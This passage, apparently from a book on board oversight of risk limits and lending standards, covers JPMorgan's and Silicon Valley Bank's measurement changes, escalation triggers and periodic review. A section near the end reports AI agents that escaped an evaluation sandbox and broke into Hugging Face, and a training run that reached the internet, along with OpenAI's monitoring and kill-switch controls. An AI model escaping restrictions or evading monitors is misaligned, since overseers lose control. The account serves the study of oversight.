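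The traders took on the extra risk that the new model allowed. By 6 April, the old model would have given a VaR of $192 million, but the new one gave $68 million, only $2 million more than when the bank adopted it. Under the old model, the office alone would have put the bank over its bankwide limit in February, March, April and May.

The office had four other kinds of limit, and the portfolio broke all of them. Between January and April the bank's own records listed more than 330 breaches. Staff criticised several of these measurements as well. One limit covered the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the price of credit risk. By mid-April the portfolio had exceeded it by more than 1,000%, and the office's senior market risk officer told an examiner that the office would replace the measurement with "something more sensible". Another model projected in February that the portfolio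 could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which a risk manager dismissed as "garbage". (One close match with the eventual loss does not prove that the model was sound.)

One measurement understated losses even when nobody changed it during a breach. The office had thresholds of $70 million for losses over one day, five days and 20 days. The bank left out of the five-day total any day that had already broken the one-day threshold, on the ground that counting it again would be a double penalty. If the traders lost $100 million on each of two days, $60 million on the third and nothing on the next two, the five-day figure would be $60 million, which is within the threshold, although the actual loss was $260 million.

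Drew, Goldman and Hogan attended the Risk Policy Committee's meeting on 20 March. By then, the portfolio had nearly tripled in size and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, nobody told the directors on the committee about the trading strategy, the growing losses or the breaches. Three days later, Drew ordered the traders to stop. On 10 May, the bank announced losses of $2 billion and went back to the old model.

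### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank did not need a new model to end a breach. It changed an assumption.

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Management put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank's securities holdings grew from $23 billion to $125 billion between 2018 and 2021.

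A bank can measure this exposure by estimating how much a rise in rates would reduce its economic value of equity, which is the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. Higher rates reduce the value of its bonds. They also reduce the present value of what it owes depositors, as long as the depositors leave their money in accounts that pay little interest. Depositors can usually withdraw whenever they like, so the bank has to assume how long they will stay. Assuming a longer stay makes the offset larger and the bank look safer.

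For example, an imaginary bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Its bonds have a duration of four years, so their value falls by roughly 4% for each percentage point that rates rise. A two-point rise would therefore cost it $8 billion on the bonds. If the bank assumes a duration of three years for its deposits, their value falls by 6%, or $5.4 billion, which reduces its loss to $2.6 billion, or 26% of its equity. That would breach a limit of 20%. If it raises the assumed duration to three and a half years, the offset grows to $6.3 billion and the loss shrinks to 17% of equity, which ends the breach without the bank selling any bonds.

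Silicon Valley Bank also changed how it measured risk after breaking its limits. It had broken its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, part of the central bank's review of the failure, cites a supervisory report from the last quarter of 2021 that recorded a breach of the limits on economic value of equity. In April 2022, the bank ended the breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of its deposits. Official interest rates were starting to rise, from 0.25% in March to 4.5% in December, and the bank was removing the hedges that would have protected it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that the bank also failed its own stress tests for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, and again changed assumptions in a way that reduced the measured risk without fully addressing the actual risk.

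The bank's own measurements had therefore shown warning signs intermittently for about five years. The Federal Reserve found that management did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board did not hold management accountable for them. Better information might not have been enough, since the Federal Reserve OIG found that the directors lacked experience of large banks and did not fully understand how the risks had accumulated. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed its own supervisors, who had noticed deficiencies in the bank's management of interest-rate risk in three successive years of examinations but issued no formal finding until November 2022.

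On 8 March 2023, the bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise capital. The bank had assumed that its depositors would stay for years, but the next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion of its $166 billion in deposits. They asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

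The change of assumptions did not cause the run, and leaving the breach open might not have prevented it, since earlier breaches had had little effect. But with the breach still open, anyone who read the risk reports would have continued to see a reason to sell bonds or buy hedges while rates were still low.

### When a new measurement is justified

Banning changes to measurements would be a mistake, because a model that overstates risk leads a lender to refuse people who would repay and a bank to hold capital that it could lend. JPMorgan's staff had some evidence that their old model overstated risk. Hagan pointed out that the bank had not lost more than its VaR on any day in the previous year, when it should have done so about 12 times. If each day independently had a 5% chance of such a loss, the chance of none in 250 days would be about three in a million.

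This evidence is weaker than it looks from the figure. Calm days tend to cluster, so they aren't independent. A good record for the whole bank is also weak evidence about one portfolio, especially one that traders were about to triple. The bank gave other reasons for the new model, including new international capital rules, and maintained that the office had worked on it for more than a year. Even if both are true, the approval could still have been rushed because of the breach.

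Later in 2012, the bank adopted a third VaR model, which reduced its overall VaR by about 20%. The subcommittee saw this as part of a pattern of lowering risk figures by changing models. A bank correcting overly cautious models would produce the same pattern, so a lower figure alone does not show whether a change is justified.

Directors can learn more by asking whether past changes raised or lowered the measured risk. If managers change models only to make them more accurate, some changes should raise it. If increases and reductions were equally likely, ten reductions in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. However, a company that began with deliberately cautious models would see more reductions than increases. At JPMorgan, the investment office's own versions of several measurements showed lower risk than those of the bank's central analysts. In March 2012, for example,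 the office estimated that the portfolio would lose $145 million if the price of credit risk rose by 10%, while the central analysts estimated $245 million.

### Rules for changing a measurement

The lender needs a rule for changing measurements, just as it has one for changing the cut-off. The credit department may propose a new definition of default, but someone who is not bound by that definition should approve it. A risk officer outside the department could approve minor corrections, and the board's risk committee could decide on changes that move a reported figure by more than, say, 5%. The rule should cover definitions, data and assumptions as well as models, because a rule limited to new models could miss a change like the one at Silicon Valley Bank.

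The rule on who may change a measurement should also cover any software that does the measuring. For example, a company might require its complaints system to miss no more than 2% of urgent cases, and might estimate the miss rate by having a second language model check a sample. If engineers replace the second model with a more lenient one, the reported miss rate falls even though the system handles complaints exactly as before.

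An independent reviewer offers little protection without the power to make the business wait. JPMorgan's model reviewers were formally separate from the investment office, but they approved the model before anyone had fixed the problems they had found. The office's own senior market risk officer said it was not his job to enforce the limits. He had formally reported to the bank's chief risk officer since 2009, but he said that this change had made no real difference.

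A reviewer has reason to delay a new measurement until it has run in parallel with the old one. The company applies both to the same cases for several months and compares the results with what happens. JPMorgan normally did this with new models but skipped it for the office's. If the new model was right, the office should have lost more than $66 million on about 5% of days, or three trading days in 60. If the old model was right and daily results followed a bell curve, it should have lost that much on about 20% of days, or 12 in 60.

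The comparison works only if the record of losses is accurate, and the traders controlled that too. They had stopped valuing their positions at the midpoint of the range quoted in the market and begun using more favourable prices within it. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, when midpoint prices would have given $593 million. A test against the reported losses would have made either model look more cautious than it was. The outcomes used in a parallel run should therefore come from people who have no stake in the result. The lender, for example, should take repayment records from the accounts department.

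While both measurements are running, the board should see the results of each, an explanation of why they differ, and a limit converted to the new measurement. The report on the lender's proposed definition of default might look like this.

| | Default at 90 days | Default at 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in default | 4,320 | 2,880 |
| Default rate | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Equivalent limit | 3% | 2% |
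| Excess over the limit | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

The lender is in breach under either definition. The directors may still keep the limit at 3% and adopt the new definition, but they would know they were allowing a default rate of 4.5% under the old definition.

At JPMorgan, Dimon knew before the change, from the request to raise the bankwide limit, that the new model would sharply cut the reported risk. In its April results, the bank reported the office's VaR as $67 million, $3 million more than in the previous quarter, without disclosing the new model. In May it published a corrected figure of $129 million.

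During a breach, the old measurement should remain in force unless the board or its committee agrees to replace it. Managers who think it is wrong can ask for a temporary increase in the limit, as JPMorgan's did in January 2012. That increase had a stated size and an expiry date, so any reader could see how much extra risk the bank was accepting. JPMorgan's written procedure required the people responsible for a limit to approve any exception. The new model ended the breach without an exception, so the office no longer needed their approval.

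If the old measurement does overstate risk, this rule may force the company to sell sound investments or turn away good customers while it waits for the committee. An old measurement may also become impossible to calculate, for example because a supplier stops providing the data. The lender could then use the most cautious substitute available until the committee meets.

Silicon Valley Bank had limits, internal stress tests and a framework of separate "lines of defence", in which risk staff and internal auditors check the work of the business units. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General judged the framework ineffective. Preventing changes to the measurements would have helped little there, because the bank had been breaking its interest-rate limits for years without having to reduce the risk. After JPMorgan's losses, the bank gave its investment office 260 limits. The Senate Permanent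 Subcommittee on Investigations doubted that this would solve the problem, since managers had ignored or explained away breaches when they had only five measurements to watch.

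## Escalation procedures

Breaching a limit changes a decision standard only if someone with authority over the standard has to respond. JPMorgan's traders kept trading through hundreds of breaches because nobody enforced the limits. An escalation procedure creates an obligation to respond by naming who must report a breach, to whom and how soon.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's approval rate drops from 60% to 58.5% in one month, although nobody has changed the cut-off. Riskier people may have applied, or a data supplier may have started leaving out some applicants' incomes, which the vendor's software counts as zero. In the second case, the lender is refusing about 250 people a month by mistake. Its procedure for such a drop might look like this.

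| Part | The lender's version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The monthly approval rate moves more than 1.14 points away from 60% |
| Sender | The analyst in the risk department who prepares the monthly figures |
| Recipient | The chief risk officer, with a copy to the chair of the board's risk committee |
| Deadline | One working day to send the message and five to answer it |
| Content | The reading, the limit, the number of people affected, what the analyst doesn't know, and the decision needed |
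| Interim action | No other changes to the system until the lender knows the cause |
| If nobody answers | The committee chair takes over the matter, and the system returns to the version the board last approved |

The trigger is a number because a manager can talk an analyst out of calling a fall "significant". Events, such as a letter from a regulator, can also be triggers. The lender should also escalate if the monthly figures haven't arrived by the fifth working day, since a broken report otherwise looks the same as a month with nothing to escalate.

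The person who escalates a concern needs nobody's permission to do so and works outside the credit department, because that department's chief earns a bigger bonus when the lender lends more. The message goes to the chief risk officer, since the recipient must have the power to change something, and a manager who can only forward the message adds delay. The sender also copies the committee chair so that a director can notice if the chief risk officer doesn't answer.

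The deadline must be shorter when harm builds up faster. If a system mistakenly refuses 250 loans a month, it will turn down nearly 60 people by mistake during a one-week wait for an answer, and more than 400 if the decision waits for a board meeting 52 days away.

An escalation message should state the possible harm. A busy reader will probably act on "we may be refusing 250 people a month by mistake" but not on "approval rates were slightly below trend", though both can describe the same month. The chair should receive the analyst's own message, since each manager who summarises it may soften it.

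If the system keeps running unchanged when a recipient doesn't reply, the recipient can approve that outcome by ignoring the message. Under the lender's procedure, a chief risk officer who doesn't reply loses control of the matter. Returning to the earlier version won't solve the problem if the supplier's data is at fault, because that version will get the same incomes wrong. In that case, the chair would do better to have loan officers check the affected refusals by hand.

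### False alarms and misses

Even if neither the system nor the mix of applicants changes, the approval rate varies a little from month to month by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. The lender receives about 16,667 applications a month, so the standard error of a 60% approval rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 16,667), or about 0.38 percentage points. A trigger set at three standard errors responds to a move of 1.14 points in either direction, and one set at two standard errors responds to a move of 0.76 points.

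Suppose the lender checks 40 such metrics every month, or 480 checks a year. If the metrics are steady and independent, each check has a 4.55% chance of showing a metric that has moved more than two standard errors by chance, and a 0.27% chance of showing one that has moved more than three. The lender would therefore expect about 22 false alarms a year with a threshold of two standard errors, and about 1.3 with a threshold of three.

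| | Trigger at 2 standard errors | Trigger at 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | About 22 | About 1.3 |
| Chance of catching a true one-point fall in a given month | 74% | 36% |
| Average number of monthly checks before the alarm | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Share of a month's alarms that are real, if one metric has shifted this much | 29% | 77% |

A true one-point fall is 2.64 standard errors. The looser trigger detects it unless random variation raises the month's figure by more than 0.64 standard errors, while the stricter one detects it only if random variation lowers the figure by at least 0.36.

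The lender has to weigh these errors against each other, as it did with the cut-off. Setting the alarm at two standard errors instead of three causes about 20 more false alarms a year. If an analyst needs a day to investigate each, that is about a month's work. But the lender also notices a one-point fall about 1.4 months sooner on average. Such a fall means 167 extra refusals a month, so if a fault caused it, the earlier alarm spares about 240 people a mistaken refusal. Even one such fault a year would probably justify the analyst's time.

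Real metrics vary more than the calculation assumes. Suppose the underlying approval rate also varies by about 0.3 points from month to month, because of the season or the lender's advertising, and the other metrics vary to the same degree. The looser trigger would then produce about 56 false alarms a year and the stricter one about nine. The lender should therefore set its triggers using several years of past readings as well as the formula. Metrics are also rarely independent. For instance, applicants' incomes and predicted default rates tend to move together. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in clusters, so a single cause can look like a dozen separate problems.

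Triggers based on standard errors also protect small groups poorly. If 500 of the month's applicants come from one region and 60% of them usually get a loan, the standard error of that region's approval rate is 2.2 percentage points. A trigger set at three standard errors would have only a 24% chance of catching a true five-point fall in a given month. The lender could add a trigger based on the size of the fall, which would cause more false alarms, or combine several months of figures for small groups, which would take longer to reveal a problem.

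### What goes to the board

With 22 false alarms a year, a board that meets seven times would have about three to discuss at every meeting. Directors would soon come to assume that alarms are false, and might dismiss a real one. The lender could instead send readings beyond two standard errors to the analyst and only those beyond three to the risk committee, which would then see about one false alarm a year.

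However, a true one-point fall has a 64% chance of not reaching the committee in any given month. Lowering the committee's trigger would bring back the false alarms. A better remedy is to add a second trigger based on quarterly data. The lender receives 50,000 applications over a quarter, which reduces the standard error to 0.22 points. A quarterly check at three standard errors catches a one-point fall that lasts the whole quarter 94% of the time, compared with 73% for three monthly checks at the same level. Across 40 metrics, it adds fewer than one false alarm every two years. But about 500 people may already have lost a loan by the time the quarter ends.

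An alarm should go to the committee, however small it is, if it concerns the conduct of the person who would normally resolve it. For example, if loan officers make more exceptions than the delegation allows, the chief credit officer should not decide whether that matters. The committee should also receive any alarm whose resolution requires choosing whose losses count, because the board has kept that choice for itself.

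The committee needs a record of who closed each alarm that did not reach the board, and why. A few directors could read ten of these cases each quarter in an hour. If they disagreed with two of the ten decisions, they would learn more about how well alarms are filtered before reaching the board than they would from the total number closed.

### Starting a discussion or stopping the system

The lender's trigger starts a discussion, and the system keeps deciding applications during it. A false alarm takes some of the analyst's and the chief risk officer's time. If the trigger stopped the system instead, each false alarm would also delay about 550 applications a day. If each stop lasted two days, the looser trigger would stop the system for about 44 days a year and delay 24,000 applications, while the stricter one would delay about 1,400.

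A stop therefore makes most sense where harm spreads quickly or is irreversible, and where a pause does relatively little damage. The lender might set the system to stop automatically if it approved somebody on the exclusion list, since this should never happen and chance can't explain it. For a drop in the approval rate, a partial stop would be better, such as having loan officers decide the borderline cases while the system handles the rest.

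A trigger that starts a discussion also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the system, while an automatic stop puts it on whoever wants to restart it. In a discussion, those who profit from continuing can ask for more evidence. Because an automatic stop takes away that advantage, managers have a strong reason to argue in advance for a looser trigger, so the board should control both the trigger and the right to restart. Otherwise the credit department could switch the system back on within minutes, and the stop would do little more than record the breach.

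### Routes that bypass management

A warning often has to pass through several people, any of whom can decide that it isn't worth passing on. If each of three managers in a chain forwards 80% of real warnings, only 51% reach the board. A second route that works half the time, independently of the first, would raise this to 76%. A company can also have many internal reporting lines but none that reaches the board. The lack of such a line at Boeing helped persuade a Delaware court to let shareholders sue the company's directors.

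Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. The head of internal audit commonly reports to the board's audit committee, which should have a say in appointing and dismissing the head. Auditors can demand records that managers are reluctant to share, such as the log of every change to the lender's cut-off. But they usually plan their work months ahead, so they are better at finding a procedure that people have stopped following than at catching a fault in its first week.

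A chief risk officer can act faster. The board can give the officer the right to call the risk committee's chair at any time and to meet the directors without the chief executive. The officer may not use this right, particularly if the chief executive sets the officer's pay. JPMorgan's chief risk officer attended the March 2012 meeting at which nobody told the directors about the breaches. Regular private meetings help somewhat, because the officer then doesn't have to request one and seem to be accusing someone.

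Whistleblowing lines let employees report concerns outside the chain of command, often anonymously. They can reveal problems that no metric covers. For example, an engineer might report that somebody changed a language model's instructions without testing the change. For automated systems, the line should also be open to vendors' staff, who may be the only people who know what an update changed. People who report concerns still risk retaliation, and they may have seen only part of what happened. Someone outside the accused department should investigate, and the audit committee's chair should see serious reports before management closes them.

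These escalation routes are less independent than they look. If the auditors, the risk officer and the credit department all read the same dashboard, a fault in it misleads all of them. Whistleblowing depends least on shared data, because employees can report what they have seen in person.

### When software decides what becomes a warning

Many companies now use AI to monitor compliance, detect unusual transactions and filter complaints. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Pierluigi Matera, a professor of comparative law, points out that these systems speed up reporting and also shape what gets reported. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he adds that the absence of a warning may reflect the model's blind spots, so a board can't conclude from it that nothing is wrong.

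He proposes that directors look for signs of a failing monitor, such as a fall in the number of alerts or a number that stays unexpectedly stable. He also suggests comparing the software's results with outside evidence, including regulators' inquiries and whistleblowers' complaints. As he reads Delaware law, directors do not consciously disregard a warning that never appears, but it may count against them if they learn that the monitor is missing risks and do nothing.

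The lender can use the expected number of false alarms to judge whether a lack of alarms suggests a monitoring fault. With 40 steady, independent metrics checked monthly and a trigger at two standard errors, it should expect five or six false alarms a quarter even if everything works perfectly. The chance of a quarter with none is about 1 in 270. Such quarters are more common when metrics move together, but the lender should still check after one whether the monitoring has broken. A single month without alarms is much weaker evidence of a fault, since it would happen by chance about one month in six.

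Alert counts can't show which warnings the system missed, but seeded test cases can help estimate how often it misses them. If the lender uses a language model to pick out urgent complaints, staff outside the team that runs the model can write clearly urgent complaints, mix them with real ones, and count how many the model passes on. A model that misses 2% of urgent complaints would still pass 50 tests without an error 36% of the time. The lender would need about 150 tests without a miss to be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 2%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of complaint that staff had thought to write.

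People have to read some of what the software discards to find problems nobody anticipated. Suppose the model handles 5,000 complaints a month, passes on 200 and suppresses 4,800. A reviewer reads 300 of the suppressed complaints, chosen at random, and finds three that were urgent. That 1% error rate implies about 48 missed complaints a month. If all 200 that the model passed on were urgent, it is missing nearly a fifth of urgent complaints. The estimate of 48 is rough, because three cases out of 300 are consistent with anything from about 10 to 140 missed complaints a month, but it would justify a larger sample.

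When a customer takes a complaint to a regulator or ombudsman, the lender can also check what the model did with the original complaint. These customers are more persistent than most, so their complaints can't provide a reliable miss rate, but a single suppressed complaint about lost housing would be enough reason to look for others. Someone who doesn't run the monitor should report the results of all three checks to the risk committee.

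### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI published an escalation rule with time limits in August 2026, a month after its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models during training and while researchers test them. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the software flags concerning activity. If the software identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

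The teams need proof only to continue, so doubt is enough to justify a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedures as calling for an immediate pause, but OpenAI's wording is that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". OpenAI does not name one person to decide if the three teams disagree, and one of the three, research, may lose days of its own work to a pause. The rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

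An incident in September tested the procedure. A model in training reached the live internet despite restrictions meant to prevent this. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff did not stop the run manually until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

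Detection was therefore quick, and most of the delay came between the alert and the stop. If the alert was the kind that starts the 30-minute clock, the teams should have paused the run about two hours earlier. The explanation suggests that staff thought they might not need to act because there had been no automatic stop. Any procedure that has both an automatic stop and a human one carries this risk. The monitoring also had gaps. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI later found similar cases that its software had not rated as severely as expected. Matera warns about this kind of blind spot, and OpenAI found it by looking beyond the original alert.

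In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that makes stopping research jobs more reliable. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job must obtain an identification number, which the software producing the model's output checks with Control Room. Once a monitoring system orders Control Room to end a job, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it denies all requests, which also stops the jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or system gives the order. Control Room therefore doesn't shorten the time that people spend deciding. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has stopped jobs or how many false alerts led to stops. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how the company has balanced false alarms against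 misses.

OpenAI has also run a form of seeded test by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, which would have left ample time for a 30-minute decision. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well it would detect new kinds of incidents.

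A board cannot meet quickly enough to take part in a decision like this, but it can decide in advance what happens when staff are unsure, and it can require prompt notice afterwards. Neither the published 30-minute rule nor the incident procedure in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a step for informing the company's board. Under the incident procedure, staff assess an incident's severity, notify "appropriate internal teams" and report to outside authorities where the law requires it. Material changes to the framework itself do go to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

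Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, that committee also oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise describes it as overseeing decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promised the committee regular reports, including on the monitoring of released models. Directors can learn of an incident from these reports, but only when the next one is due. The *Frontier Governance Framework* only summarises OpenAI's internal plan for responding to safety incidents, and the full plan may contain a faster route to the committee.

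## Periodic review

An escalation procedure starts when a measure exceeds its limit, but a decision standard can become unsuitable while every measure stays within its limits. Suppose the hypothetical lender earns $400 on each good loan and loses $4,600 on each default, the 11.5 ratio behind its 8% cut-off. Competitors then force it to charge less interest, and its profit on a good loan falls to $300. The system still applies the cut-off correctly and the model still predicts defaults accurately, so nothing triggers an escalation. Yet the best cut-off is now about 6.1%. Lending to the 10,000 borrowers with predicted default probabilities between 6% and 8% used to earn $500,000 a year and now loses $430,000.

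A periodic review can catch this if directors ask whether they would choose the standard again, as well as whether the company is following it and whether it still predicts what it should. The lender would pass a review limited to compliance and prediction. For its directors to learn that 8% no longer suits the business, somebody would have to recalculate the cut-off with the new profit figure and show them the result.

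### What reports usually cover

Most reports cover compliance and prediction, because supervisors ask for results on both and staff can measure them from records they already keep. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require large banks in the euro area to report validation results for all their approved internal models of credit and market risk. In Britain, Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring* (2024) gives lenders a template with worked examples on accuracy, stability, scoring strategy and "discrimination", which here means how well a score separates good payers from bad ones.

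To decide whether it would choose the standard again, the board needs alternatives to compare as well as measurements, and the directors have to decide again whose losses count. The credit department can't make that decision for them, and it has little reason to reopen the matter because it proposed the standard. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners of credit card lenders, comes closer than most documents to calling for such a review. Under it, examiners assess how management periodically reviews the underwriting standards themselves. However, the criteria are the bank's soundness and lending conditions, so a bank could satisfy them without considering the people it refuses.

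### What a review pack should contain

The papers for the lender's directors should start by comparing outcomes with predictions in each band, because errors in different bands can cancel out. Suppose the model predicted 3,600 defaults among 120,000 loans, including 700 in the band between 6% and 8%, and exactly 3,600 borrowers defaulted. If 850 of those defaults came from that band, its default rate was 8.5%, and the lender lost about $250,000 on a group that it expected to be profitable. Chance alone would rarely move the band's total by more than about 50. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), another chapter of the manual, suggests a simpler version of this comparison, checking whether late payments rise with predicted risk from one score interval to the next.

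Reviews should report the outcomes of overrides separately. Suppose loan officers approved 1,200 applicants the system would have refused, and the model gave them an average default probability of 10%. If only 60 default instead of the expected 120, the officers have information the model lacks, and the lender should try to record it. If 200 default, the lender should restrict overrides. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score" and makes the scoring system's success harder to measure.

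Complaints and appeals can reveal faults that don't show up in averages, though only persistent people appeal. If 2,000 refused applicants appeal and officers reverse 300 of the refusals, the directors should ask what those 300 had in common. If 200 of them had no recorded income, the vendor's default setting for missing incomes is probably wrong, and many people who never appealed may have been refused loans for the same reason.

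Results by group are easy to misread. Suppose the model is perfectly accurate and every borrower has a default probability of either 2% or 7%. If 10% of one group's borrowers and half of another's are at 7%, the groups' default rates will be 2.5% and 4.5%, even though the lender held everyone to the same cut-off. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that approval rates can also mislead, because groups may differ in creditworthiness.

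Coots and colleagues compared profits on 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return on every group. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The researchers traced these gaps partly to underwriting that underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. This explanation is less certain than the profit figures, because the platform withheld its risk score and the researchers had to test a substitute model trained on the same inputs. The platform had also estimated race and gender largely from names.

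If the hypothetical lender's model overstated every woman's risk by a third, it would give a woman with a true default probability of 6.5% an estimate of 8.7%, and the system would refuse her a loan. Adding gender to the model would correct the error but, according to Coots and colleagues, would violate US fair lending law. The lender would have to look for other data that improves its predictions for women, and the board would have to decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime.

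The pack should also list every change to the model, data, instructions and measurements since the last review, and give the share of decisions that now differ from those the last board-approved version would have made. The FDIC warned five years before JPMorgan's losses that inappropriate changes to a model can end in "dodging risk limits or disguising losses".

Directors can't say whether they would choose 8% again without seeing the alternatives. If they rejected 6% and 10% last time, the board pack should show all three options with current figures.

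| Cut-off | Loans a year | Expected defaults | Profit if a good loan earns $400 | Profit if a good loan earns $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 110,000 | 2,900 | $29.5 million | $18.8 million |
| 8% | 120,000 | 3,600 | $30.0 million | $18.4 million |
| 10% | 130,000 | 4,500 | $29.5 million | $17.0 million |

When a good loan earned $400, a 10% cut-off would have cost the lender about $500,000 a year, less than 2% of its profit. Another 9,100 people would have received loans and repaid them, and another 900 would have received loans and defaulted. Some directors might have thought this worth the lost profit. With a good loan earning $300, the same cut-off costs $1.4 million a year, and 6% is the most profitable of the three cut-offs.

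Finally, the lender can run a rival model over the same applications. The FDIC calls this benchmarking and says it gives results sooner than waiting for defaults. A disagreement doesn't prove the current model wrong, because the rival may use different data or methods. Suppose that, of last quarter's 50,000 applicants, the rival would refuse 1,000 whom the lender approved and approve 1,000 whom the lender refused. In about a year the lender will know how many of the 1,000 it approved have defaulted, but it will have no such record for the 1,000 it refused.

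### Outcomes that refused applicants never show

When a lender approves a loan by mistake, the default eventually appears in its accounts, but it has no record of whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Managers who respond only to the errors they can see will tend to tighten the standard. Their tests will also be misleading. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants.

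More data of the same kind does not help. Put in lending terms, an example from Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, has known outcomes for only 25% of a population, and half of those are defaults. A model that predicts repayment for everyone and one that predicts default for everyone are each wrong on half the known cases. If everybody else would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the whole population and the second about 87.5%. If everybody else would have defaulted, the figures are reversed. Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a toy case in which a model learns only from the people it accepts, all of whom have good outcomes, so refitting pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

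Lenders often use the behaviour of approved applicants to estimate how refused ones would have behaved, a method called reject inference. Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind it in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). The estimates can also be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones and took the results as evidence that the rejections were "data-driven rather than arbitrary". The model had no record of how such applicants repay, so its agreement with the rejections is weak evidence that they were justified.

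The lender could instead approve a few of the people it would normally refuse. The FDIC considers this too expensive to do just to improve the model, which is true for very risky applicants but much less so near the cut-off, where loans almost break even. Suppose the lender approves 500 randomly chosen applicants with predicted default probabilities between 8% and 10%. If 9% of them default, it loses $207,000 on the defaults and earns $182,000 on the other loans, for a net cost of $25,000. The same test on applicants with a 30% chance of default would cost $550,000. With 500 loans, a true default rate of 9% will usually produce an observed rate between 6.5% and 11.5%. The test could therefore show that the model badly overstates this group's risk, but not whether the true rate is 8% or 9%.

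Random selection matters because loan officers' overrides are not a fair sample. Officers may act on information about an applicant that the lender never recorded, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses for judges. The experiment would also harm some applicants, since about 45 would default on loans they would not otherwise have received. The board itself should therefore decide whether to run it.

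A review can also state how wrong the estimates might be. In Mansouri's method, the user sets a limit on how far the odds of default among people whose outcomes are hidden can differ from the odds among similar people whose outcomes are known. If 9% of applicants approved by override defaulted, and the odds among similar refused applicants could be anywhere from half to twice as high, the refused group's default rate lies between 4.7% and 16.5%. A cut-off of 8% might therefore be too strict or too lenient for that group. The method also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval, which is not the case when a cut-off has no exceptions.

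Missing outcomes sometimes exist in other organisations' records. A credit bureau might have data on how a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender, though that loan may have had different terms. Mansouri hid some known loan repayments and recovered about 16% of them, choosing those that would most reduce the uncertainty about the largest prediction errors. This removed 61% of that uncertainty in the median case, compared with 16% when the repayments were chosen at random. A lender that pays for each record should therefore choose carefully which ones to buy.

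### The population stability index

Defaults on approved loans also take up to a year to appear. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, banks check whether their customers still resemble the people on whom the developers built the model. The most common measure is the population stability index. It divides people into bands and compares each band's actual share *a* with its expected share *e*:

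PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*).

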